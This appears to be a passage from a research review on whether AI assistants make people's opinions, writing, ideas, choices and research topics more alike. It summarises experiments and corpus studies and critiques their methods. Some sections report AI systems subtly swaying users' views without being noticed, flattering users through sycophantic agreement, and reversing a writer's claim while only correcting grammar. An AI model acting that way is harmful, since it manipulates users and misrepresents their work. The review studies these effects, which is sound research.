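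Even a clear shift may reduce variety only slightly when opinions start out evenly divided. In Jakesch and colleagues' control group, 35 per cent thought social media was good for society, 33 per cent thought it was not and the rest were undecided, which gives an effective number of answers of 3.0. If 45 per cent were in favour and the rest were split evenly between the other two answers, it would be 2.8. If half the population used an assistant that favoured social media and half used one that criticised it, variety might not fall at all. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the more worrying case, in which many people use the same biased model.

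The researchers deliberately gave these assistants strong biases to find out what was possible. Assistants that the public uses may be less biased, or biased differently from topic to topic. The topics in these experiments were also public issues with two familiar sides. An earlier experiment is closer to problem framing because it concerned what people choose to bring up. Its abstract, listed with *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the preprint of the later work, describes 200 people who used a writing assistant to introduce themselves to others. The assistant was biased toward suggesting their interests, their work or hospitality, and the results suggest that such a bias may change what people say about themselves.

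People may also follow an AI that openly gives its own answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials in which the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of those in which it agreed. These rates measure uptake directly, but people probably give up a judgment about unfamiliar faces more easily than a view of their own marriage.

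People seem to conform more to an AI's answer when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some heard a group of actors all give an answer that most people would reject. Others heard that answer from what they believed was an AI, with or without a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, scores averaged 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

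The supposed AI was a set of recordings that a researcher played, and real assistants seldom give answers that nearly everyone rejects. But an assistant that reframes a problem usually gives reasons, so experiments that test answers without reasons may understate its influence.

### What people noticed

If people could tell when an assistant was influencing them, they might resist the influence, or at least decide whether they wanted it. Several of these experiments recorded both how much people were influenced and what they thought of the assistant.

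| Experiment | Effect on people | What they noticed or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions moved about 0.2 standard deviations towards the assistant's side | 10 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced if they shared the assistant's view, 30 per cent if they did not |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale | Most found the suggestions reasonable and balanced |
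| Rahman and colleagues | Values moved 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal interests | Ratings of the LLM did not predict who moved |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Opposite camps moved 0.22 standard deviations closer with the standard chatbot, and 0.03 with the more sycophantic one | The sycophantic chatbot scored only 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale |
| Shin and colleagues | Frames became no more novel or useful | People rated the LLM as a good support for creative work |

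Judging by Jakesch and colleagues' figures, people mainly notice a bias when it goes against them, and often not even then. More than half of those whose views the assistant contradicted still called it balanced. About 34 per cent of the people it agreed with said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 per cent of those it disagreed with. People may find it easier to say that a like-minded helper inspired them than to admit that an opponent changed their mind.

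Favourable ratings are therefore a poor guide to an assistant's influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, seven ratings, including trust, likeability and the quality of the assistant's responses, together explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people's values moved, an amount that could be due to chance. Companies that rely on users' ratings would have had little sign that those values had moved.

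Telling people about a bias has had mixed results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others afterwards, and neither made any difference. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

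Other warnings have worked. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings reduced the effect of an LLM's political persuasion by about 48 per cent. A general warning worked as well as a specific one. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased.

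The most likely reason for the difference is that the successful warnings were about an LLM that was openly arguing with people. Someone who knows they are in an argument can look for weak points and answer back. Words that appear in a person's own essay don't look like an opponent's argument, and neither does a chatbot's agreement. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings, and none compared the two situations directly. Even where the warnings worked, about half the effect remained.

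An assistant that reframes a problem falls between these cases. When it suggests that the trouble with a colleague is about how the meetings run, the user can see the suggestion and reject it. The assistant's choice of which considerations to mention is much harder to see, and it was apparently enough to shift people's values in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A warning about bias would be little help there, because the user has no obvious side to guard against. No one can tell from a single conversation whether the assistant is suggesting the same thing to thousands of other people with a similar complaint. Participants in these experiments weren't told what the assistant had suggested to others, so the results can't show whether people would hold on to their own frame more firmly if they knew.

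## Ideas, writing and choices compared across groups

Researchers can check whether an assistant makes people more alike by giving many people the same task and comparing the results. They have done this with stories, essays, ideas and choices of films. Most experiments on opinions and decisions don't measure how alike people's results become.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most of these researchers convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, as Jiang and colleagues did, and calculate the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings. They multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

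Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a plain meaning. But suppose two were enough, one for the amount of danger in a story and one for the amount of friendship. Three people write about the sea. A treasure hunt gets (4, 3), a shipwreck gets (3, 4), and a lighthouse keeper's friendship with a seal gets (0, 5). As vectors, all three have length 5, so the similarity of the treasure hunt and the shipwreck is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The lighthouse story scores 0.80 with the shipwreck and 0.60 with the treasure hunt, so the average similarity is 0.79.

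Now suppose the third writer takes an idea from an AI and writes a second treasure hunt instead, also at (4, 3). The average similarity rises to 0.97. The new story may well be better than the one about the seal, which would raise the average quality too. Both averages can rise at once because, as *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains, quality is a property of a single idea and diversity of a set of ideas.

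Cosine similarity can rise without anyone converging. Suppose the AI adds three points of danger and three of friendship to each of the original stories. The gaps between the stories stay the same, but their average similarity rises from 0.79 to 0.93. Researchers can't distinguish this shared shift from convergence using the score alone.

### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) set the pattern for this research. In the study, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of the writers offered ideas, 88 per cent requested at least one. Another 600 people then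 rated the stories.

Writers who could request five ideas wrote stories that raters found 8.1 per cent more novel and 9.0 per cent more useful (suitable for the audience and publishable) than stories by people who wrote alone. Writers who scored low on a separate creativity test gained most, which brought them up to the level of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could request one AI idea and by 0.72 when they could request up to five. Doshi and Hauser report that the scores of people who wrote alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. Both increases were less than one point out of 100, so the percentages do not mean that the stories became a tenth more alike. Stories by writers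 who could request ideas were also about 4 points closer to an AI idea than stories by people who wrote alone, which suggests that the writers anchored on the ideas they saw.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the AI's idea but readers end up with a narrower range of stories. Each rater read only six stories, so raters could hardly penalise the sameness.

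The setup probably contributed to the sameness, because everyone who wrote about the sea triggered the same request to GPT-4 and couldn't ask for anything different. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with ideas from ten varied AI personas, and the stories stayed as diverse as those of people writing alone.

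The kind of help the AI gives also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had people write metaphors alone, with metaphors suggested by an AI, or with an AI that only helped explain the metaphors they had invented. Each metaphor's similarity to its group's average was about 0.4 for people working alone. AI suggestions raised this by 0.036. Help with the explanation raised it by 0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change. The metaphors written with AI suggestions also got better ratings, so writers again had a reason to choose the kind of help that reduced variety.

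When Dong and Yakura also compared the explanations, however, help with explaining made people's texts at least as alike as AI suggestions did. The ideas stayed varied, but the wording moved towards a common style. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that LLMs can do the opposite, making wording more varied and the underlying ideas more alike. A similarity score for whole texts could miss either pattern.

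### The effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations towards more similar output. To see what that means, pick one AI-assisted text and one unassisted text at random. If similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the assisted text will be the more typical of its group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

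The researchers found that the effect held up under their checks and that publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often, did not explain it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and there was no strong evidence of differences among open tasks, writing and visual art.

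People who bring a difficulty to an assistant usually want something specific, so their situation is more like the public transport task than the paperclip one. But a defined problem already has a frame, since everyone who tries to improve public transport has accepted that transport is the problem. The result therefore shows that AI narrows the range of solutions, but not whether it narrows the range of frames.

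De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that the effect, though subtle in a single use, may become important because so many people use similar systems. But these studies compare groups in which everybody could use AI with groups in which nobody could, so their results already reflect full adoption for one task. If more people used AI, the population would move towards the AI group's level of similarity but not past it. A larger effect would require something the experiments mostly leave out, such as repeated use or people learning from one another's AI-assisted work.

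The average may also hide large differences. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier meta-analysis, found that the gains in creativity from AI varied greatly between studies, and that output became more homogeneous only in some settings. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers had tested only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

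The trade-off also appears outside writing. A review, *AI and jobs* (2025), describes a 2024 study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. Their play improved, but across the platform they converged on similar openings. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while people working with AI proposed more feasible and valuable ones. As with decisions, variety can fall because people have learned something, as when chess players abandon a bad opening or, perhaps, when contestants drop an impractical idea. Similarity scores can't show whether a fall in variety reflects learning.

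### Essays that change their argument

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 had it write much of the essay. The other 28, the light users, wrote most of their essays themselves and used it mainly for information or advice. Twelve of the 55 refused to have it generate their essay at all.

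In a plot of embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a region that contained no unassisted essays. Light users' essays were spread out much like the control group's. Heavy users were also 68.9 per cent more likely than the control group to stay neutral on the question. They said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

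This comparison isn't randomized, because people were randomly offered the LLM but chose how much to use it. Those who had it do the writing may have started with weaker opinions about money, and nobody asked for their opinions beforehand. If the light users stayed neutral as often as the control group, the increase in neutrality among everyone offered the LLM would be about 34 per cent, or half the reported figure.

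LLMs write most of a heavy user's essay, and the similarity of LLM essays is well established. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays. However, an increase in neutral essays would not necessarily reduce the variety of opinion, since the three positions could become more evenly balanced if few people had been neutral before.

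Abdulhai and colleagues then tested editing, which gives the LLM less freedom. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Three LLMs revised the same drafts. The LLMs made large changes in roughly the same direction, while the students had made small changes in many directions. When Claude Haiku corrected one essay's grammar, it changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, though the essay still concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars.

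The size of these shifts depends heavily on the instruction. Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even for "minimal" edits, but their prompt for those edits told the LLMs to rewrite the essay at a similar length. When they asked only for grammar corrections and left out the expert's comments, the essays shifted by 0.010 to 0.013 on their measure of change in meaning. With the comments included, two of the LLMs changed the meaning about three times as much. People who want to keep their own argument can therefore limit the change by asking for narrower edits, although a single altered phrase can still reverse a sentence's meaning, as in the Claude example.

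Their last study is the closest to problem framing, because it concerns what people treat as relevant. It compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with one human and one LLM review for each paper. The LLM reviews commented more on reproducibility (by 136 per cent) and scalability (by 84 per cent), and less on clarity and on how relevant the research was. Their scores were also about 0.3 points higher (4.43 against 4.13), although the paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point.

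Reviewers with different criteria see different problems in the same paper. The result shows that the criteria shifted, but not that they narrowed. While only some reviewers use LLMs, a paper may face a wider range of demands than before. If nearly all reviewers used them, whatever human reviewers notice and LLMs neglect would come up less often.

### Whose style people converge on

When people from different cultures use the same assistant, convergence may mean that one group moves towards another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. They all wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

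With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. Their preferences shifted towards Western items, and some described Indian food and festivals as a Western outsider might. Such descriptions resemble a change of frame, since the subject stays the same but the point of view changes. The suggestions also saved American participants more time than Indian participants, who had to do more work for a similar benefit.

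Dong and Yakura found that, without AI, people whose first language was not English invented a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers did. When the AI supplied ideas, metaphors became more alike in both groups, and the gap in variety between the groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. However, the change in the gap was not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage is weak. Participants who worked with the AI in their own language tended to keep more variety, though that comparison was also exploratory.

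These findings are a reason to look at differences between groups as well as within them. Each country's essays could stay as varied as before while becoming more like the other country's, and a study in only one country would miss that loss of difference.

### Choices that people hand over

When an agent picks a film or books a restaurant, the person no longer has a chance to reject its suggestion. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested what this does to people's tastes. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages the user already followed. A generic agent saw only the two pages, while a personalized agent also saw the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a short profile based on their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

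In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for them, and the personalized agents used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Matz and colleagues measured the distinctiveness of the choices by how unpopular the chosen items were, and also measured how wide a range each person's choices covered. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, from the baseline in the first study and from people's own choices in the second.

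| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook pages** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Range of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| **Films, books and podcasts** | | |
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Range of topics | +0.29 | −0.02 (no clear change) |
| Range of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent steered people towards popular items. This effect was very large in the second study, where the agent had no information about the person and so no basis for giving two people different films. Personalization reduced or reversed the effect but tended to narrow the range of each person's choices. Both the pull towards popular items and the narrowing grew when agents chose one item at a time, and when personalized agents relied on a person's past choices of the same kind.

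Personalization may have protected variety less than these figures suggest, because popularity is an indirect measure of how alike people are. If the personalized agent had chosen the same obscure documentary for all 348 people, it would have scored as highly distinctive. Counting how often two people's lists overlap would measure similarity directly. Most of the personalized agents also failed to give more unusual items to people with more unusual tastes, and only those that had seen the person's actual choices of films, books or podcasts did this reasonably well.

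Letting ChatGPT choose seems to matter more than getting guidance from it. The researchers sorted the lists at random, in an order ChatGPT recommended for anyone, or in an order it recommended for each person, and the participants then chose for themselves. With all 150 items still available, the order barely affected how distinctive or varied people's choices were.

An assistant that remembers its users could have a similar effect on how they frame problems. If it has learned that someone avoids conflict, it may keep interpreting that person's troubles as conflict avoidance. Personalization could therefore keep frames varied across the population while each person considers fewer alternatives. This is speculation, extrapolated from entertainment choices.

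### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found the opposite effect in an experiment with 844 volunteers from 48 countries. Participants ranked some example ideas, then thought of creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the others, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each new idea became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

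Ideas were more diverse in the conditions with many AI examples than in the control condition. The difference was 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every distance between ideas in the AI condition was greater than every distance in the control condition. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect on diversity. AI examples did not make individual ideas more or less creative.

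Ideas in the control chains grew more alike as each person built on the previous ones, but heavy exposure to AI ideas prevented this. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted the convergence because they came from outside the group. They also note that participants only saw the AI's ideas and never worked with it, which may be why their result differs from Doshi and Hauser's.

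The studies' baselines probably explain part of the difference too. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people working alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who were already copying one another. Someone with a difficult colleague may be closer to the second case. If they would otherwise ask three friends from the same office who all think the colleague is rude, an assistant that suggests looking at how the meetings run could add a frame the group lacked.

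This works only while the AI's ideas are unusual within the group. The experiment restarted each chain after 20 ideas and always mixed AI examples with human ones. If everybody took ideas from the same assistant and passed them on, those ideas would no longer differ from what the group already thought. The experiment also used GPT-3.5 and asked participants for one short idea about a household object, so the size of the effect may not carry over to more serious problems.

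### From stories to problem frames

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave everyone the same problem. If a hundred people write the same story about a treasure hunt, they agree only on how to carry out an assignment someone else set. Story ideas and film choices aren't goals, and taking a story idea from an AI doesn't necessarily change how a person sees their own life.

The difference between supplying an idea and polishing one may still apply to how people frame problems, however. Someone who asks "How do I get my colleague to stop interrupting me?" has already framed the problem, just as Dong and Yakura's participants brought their own metaphors. An assistant that accepts the question and writes a script for the conversation is polishing. The evidence suggests that people's frames would then stay varied while their scripts began to sound alike. This may be the usual case,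 since Cheng and colleagues found that LLMs rarely question the framing of requests for advice.

Other people write something like "I dread going to work and I don't know why". They haven't yet defined the problem, so whatever the assistant suggests is likely to be the first definition they consider. Their request is much closer to asking for a story idea, and the narrowing that Doshi and Hauser found seems most likely to recur here. Current research doesn't show how many requests for advice are this open.

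Researchers could test this directly with Dong and Yakura's design. They could describe an unclear situation to three groups and ask what each person thinks the problem is. The first group would work alone, the second would see an assistant's suggested frames before answering, and the third would commit to a frame before the assistant helped develop it. Sorting the answers into categories would avoid the ambiguity of similarity scores. If the second group had a lower effective number of frames than the other two, whether people think before asking the assistant would matter more than whether they use one.

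## Lasting effects and changes in public writing and research topics

Many people could adopt an assistant's new framing of a problem and then return to their old one, leaving little lasting change. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in values had almost disappeared by the next task. Other researchers have waited longer before testing people again, and some have looked for lasting changes in what whole populations write, say and study.

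### A month after ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students through a week of creative tasks. Each day the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, then devised new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7. On days 2 to 6, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. About a month later, all of them worked without ChatGPT to list uses for a sponge.

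While they had ChatGPT, the students' ideas were more novel and more useful than the control group's. On day 7 this advantage disappeared. The researchers also turned the answers into embeddings and calculated how similar they were. These are the average scores for the object task:

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
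| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| A month later | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

A month later, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than non-users' ideas, though the gap was a little under half what it had been during use. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain in creativity is temporary but the similarity persists.

If the influence were fading, the gap should have shrunk after day 7, but it doubled over the following month. On another measure, the two groups' ideas covered equal areas of a two-dimensional map on day 7 (0.22 each), but a month later the former ChatGPT users' ideas covered less (0.15 against 0.23). The later gap may partly reflect students' continued use of ChatGPT during that month. It may also be peculiar to sponges, the only object in the follow-up.

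The statistics also need careful reading because each student listed about six ideas, and each idea belongs to many pairs. If the test counted every pair as a separate observation, it would make a small difference between two groups of about 30 students look much more certain than it is. The paper is also inconsistent about the follow-up. The text reports no difference in novelty between the groups, but one table shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users.

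The Substack writer birolbaskan, in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, notes that the study went viral because of a much stronger claim, that using ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming might have permanently harmed people. A single follow-up with 61 students a month later can't support that claim. Liu and colleagues call for longer follow-ups and acknowledge that their sample may not be representative.

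Other follow-ups give some support. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* found that people who had received strategies from an LLM later produced a less varied set of ideas when they worked alone. A strategy is a way of approaching a task, so it is more like a frame than a finished idea is, and it may carry over more easily to the next task. But the study measured variety within each person's ideas, and the later task came soon after the help. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis looked separately at studies that gave people new tasks after they stopped using AI. The evidence that the sameness carries over is still preliminary.

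AI's effects on people's opinions may last longer than its effects on their ideas, though the best-known claim of this looks doubtful. According to 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, biased autocomplete suggestions still influenced people's views on social media and the death penalty in surveys weeks later. This may be a misunderstanding, because in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, which covered the death penalty, the gap of weeks came before the writing task and so can't show whether the change lasted.

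### Three ways for public writing to become more alike

Experiments with a few dozen students can't show whether a society has changed, so researchers compare large collections of text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the newer texts are more alike, there are three possible explanations. People may have come to think more alike. They may think as differently as before but phrase things similarly because an LLM polishes their sentences. Or people may not have changed, and LLMs write more of the text.

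Only the first of these would mean that people define problems more alike, but the second could lead to it if wording gradually affects thought. Text produced without an LLM, such as supervised essays or unscripted conversation, would help tell the two apart. Most public text can't provide this evidence because no one recorded whether people used an LLM to write it.

Under the third reading, a collection's measured variety can change even though human writers are as distinctive as before. Suppose a feature such as text length has a variance of 1 in human texts and 0.5 in LLM texts, with the same average in both. If LLMs write a fifth of the collection, its variance is 0.90. If the LLM texts are instead longer on average by one standard deviation of the human texts, the variance is 1.06, because the two groups have different averages. More LLM text can therefore make a collection look more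 varied at first, and less varied once LLMs write most of it.

### Writing before and after ChatGPT

Zhivar Sourati, who led the review warning that LLMs could constrain how people frame problems, also led the largest study of changes in writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, used more than 880,000 texts. The historical part covered 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from January 2018 to November 2024, and 379,583 local news articles from January 2018 to November 2023.

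They scored each text on five measures of complexity, including how many different words it uses and how far apart grammatically linked words are. Another measure is the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same. The effective number of frames is based on the same calculation, applied to frames instead of words. For each month, they calculated how much the scores varied between texts and averaged the results. A low average means that the month's texts were about equally complex, whatever their subjects.

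They then tested whether the trend changed when ChatGPT was released. Their statistical model fits a straight line to the monthly values before the release, and allows a jump on that date and a different slope afterwards. They also used a Granger test, which checks whether the earlier share of AI-written text helps predict a month's variation better than past variation alone. They estimated that share with Binoculars, a program that flags texts whose wording is unusually predictable to a language model.

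| Texts | Before the release | At the release | Afterwards | Does the earlier AI share help predict variation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Falling | No clear jump | Falling faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Falling | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling, but only just significant | No |

Variation fell after the release in all three collections, which is fairly good evidence of a real change. The evidence linking that change to AI use is weaker. Sourati and colleagues describe both an immediate and a gradual drop, but variation dropped immediately only in the news articles, the collection in which the AI share did not help predict variation. They suggest that editors' standards may limit the effect in news.

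The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. By the model's estimates, their variety declined nearly three times as fast afterwards, so ChatGPT may have accelerated a trend that had other causes.

The Granger result for Reddit depends on a very flexible model that uses the AI share and the variation in each of the previous 20 months, so it estimates 41 numbers from 62 months of data. Most of those months came before ChatGPT's release, when the detector's readings were presumably mostly false alarms. The test can show that the AI share helps predict later variation, but not whether more AI text means more or less variation. The conclusion that it means less comes from seeing the AI share rise while variation falls.

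Average scores on the five measures rose over the period, while the differences between texts shrank. There was therefore both a common shift towards richer wording and convergence. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), wrongly describes the sustained effect as a fall in the complexity of language.

### What else changed after 2022

A break on one date can't show whether ChatGPT or something else that changed at about the same time caused it. In computer science, the most obvious alternative explanation is a change in topics, because LLMs became a dominant subject after 2022. Papers about the same subject share vocabulary and tend to report results in the same way. The measures of complexity ignore what a text is about, which reduces this problem, but topic can still affect sentence length and range of vocabulary.

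Platforms also change, since a writing forum may attract different members or its moderators may change what they remove. The news collection covers only a year after ChatGPT's release, so one change in a site's practices could affect it a lot. A stronger design would compare these texts with a similar collection that ChatGPT hardly influenced, perhaps in a language it handled badly. If only the collection exposed to ChatGPT became more uniform, changes in topics and platforms would be less convincing explanations.

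Text written wholly by AI is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the detector is best at finding such text and less reliable on text that mixes human and AI writing. One way to separate the explanations would be to drop the flagged texts and measure the variation among the rest. If variation still fell, that would point to light AI editing or a change in how people write.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compared scientific papers by the same first authors before and after ChatGPT. It estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points in countries where English is not the main language, and by 4.6 points in English-speaking countries. If LLMs wrote 6.6 per cent of a collection, and their texts had the same average as people's but half the variance, the collection's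 variance would fall by only about 3 per cent. The share of AI-generated sentences has probably grown since, and the estimate may not include lightly edited sentences.

Some of the convergence may come from non-native English speakers catching up with native speakers. Ali Furkan Kalay analysed over a million abstracts and found that all researchers' writing became more sophisticated after ChatGPT's release, with the largest gains for non-native speakers. If they had written simpler English because they lacked the words, the gap would narrow without anyone losing an idea. Kalay inferred who was a native speaker from the origin of their names, which is a rough guide.

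### Same meaning, more uniform style

Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problems of dates and platforms. They had three LLMs (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that the rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, which is a reduction of about 11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation.

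For the two main requests, rephrasing and correcting grammar, the variance fell clearly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, request and type of text. In another, it fell by an amount that could be due to chance. When Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, it rose by about 23 per cent.

The rewritten texts mostly kept their original meaning. Embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases, and four of the researchers rated nearly all of the 20 pairs they checked as very similar. This supports the view that only people's writing is becoming more alike. But two very similar texts can still differ in an important way. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, changing one phrase reversed a claim about self-driving cars.

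A person's outlook can also show in style. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess writers' age, party, personality and moral values from their own words, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six points on average but stayed above chance. Rewriting tended to make the writers seem older, more Democratic and less empathetic. This is a shared shift in how people come across in writing, and it is not evidence of what they believe.

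The researchers also tracked particular kinds of words. For instance, people who value loyalty use slightly more words about friends, and this link was no longer statistically significant after rewriting. But the correlation was already very weak and only fell from 0.075 to 0.060, so this is only weak evidence of a change in what people treat as relevant.

### What applicants write about themselves

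College personal statements are a better place to look for changes in framing, because applicants have to decide what their story is about. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares essays from 372,793 applicants to four US universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The newer essays used more varied words, but their sentences expressed a narrower range of ideas and their themes were less distinct from one another.

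This fits the rise in average complexity that Sourati and colleagues found, since each essay can have a richer vocabulary while the essays as a group become more alike. It is also a reason not to rely on impressions. The later essays seemed more creative because the effect of their richer vocabulary outweighed that of their more similar ideas.

The essays' themes converged but their wording did not, which is evidence against the view that people only phrase things alike. This doesn't show that applicants now understand their lives in more similar ways. An applicant who lets ChatGPT choose a theme may submit an essay about resilience and still think about their childhood as before. A controlled experiment reproduced the pattern, which suggests that AI use can cause it but doesn't settle how much of the change in real applications came from AI.

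The shift was largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities, but part of it may have another cause. In June 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions. The ruling gave universities reason to reword their essay questions and applicants reason to rethink how they wrote about race, so a simple before-and-after comparison would combine its effects with ChatGPT's. Many applicants also follow shared advice about what admissions officers like, and that advice changes from year to year.

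### What scientists choose to study

Scientists decide which problems deserve attention when they choose research topics, so the range of topics they study is the closest thing to a population-wide record of how people define problems. The record is imperfect because teams studying the same topic can define the problem differently. One team working on antibiotic resistance may see the problem as overprescription, and another as a shortage of new drugs.

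*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, which *Nature* published in January 2026, examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The study covers the natural sciences, where researchers apply AI methods, and leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop them. Zhao (2026) reports in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers, received five times as many citations and reached leadership roles sooner. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other research did.

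Papers that used AI also led to less interaction between scientists. Gizmodo, reporting on the early version of the study, put the drop in follow-on engagement at 24 per cent, meaning papers that cited one another as well as the original. The researchers call this "lonely crowds", with many people working on the same popular topics but interacting little.

Individual scientists gain from using AI while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. This resembles the pattern Doshi and Hauser found in stories, but the mechanism is different. Most of the AI in these papers was conventional machine learning, such as programs that classify images or predict measurements from data, and scientists did not discuss research questions with it. These tools attract people to the problems they can help solve, which are usually the ones with plenty of data. The analysis of generative AI is only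 preliminary.

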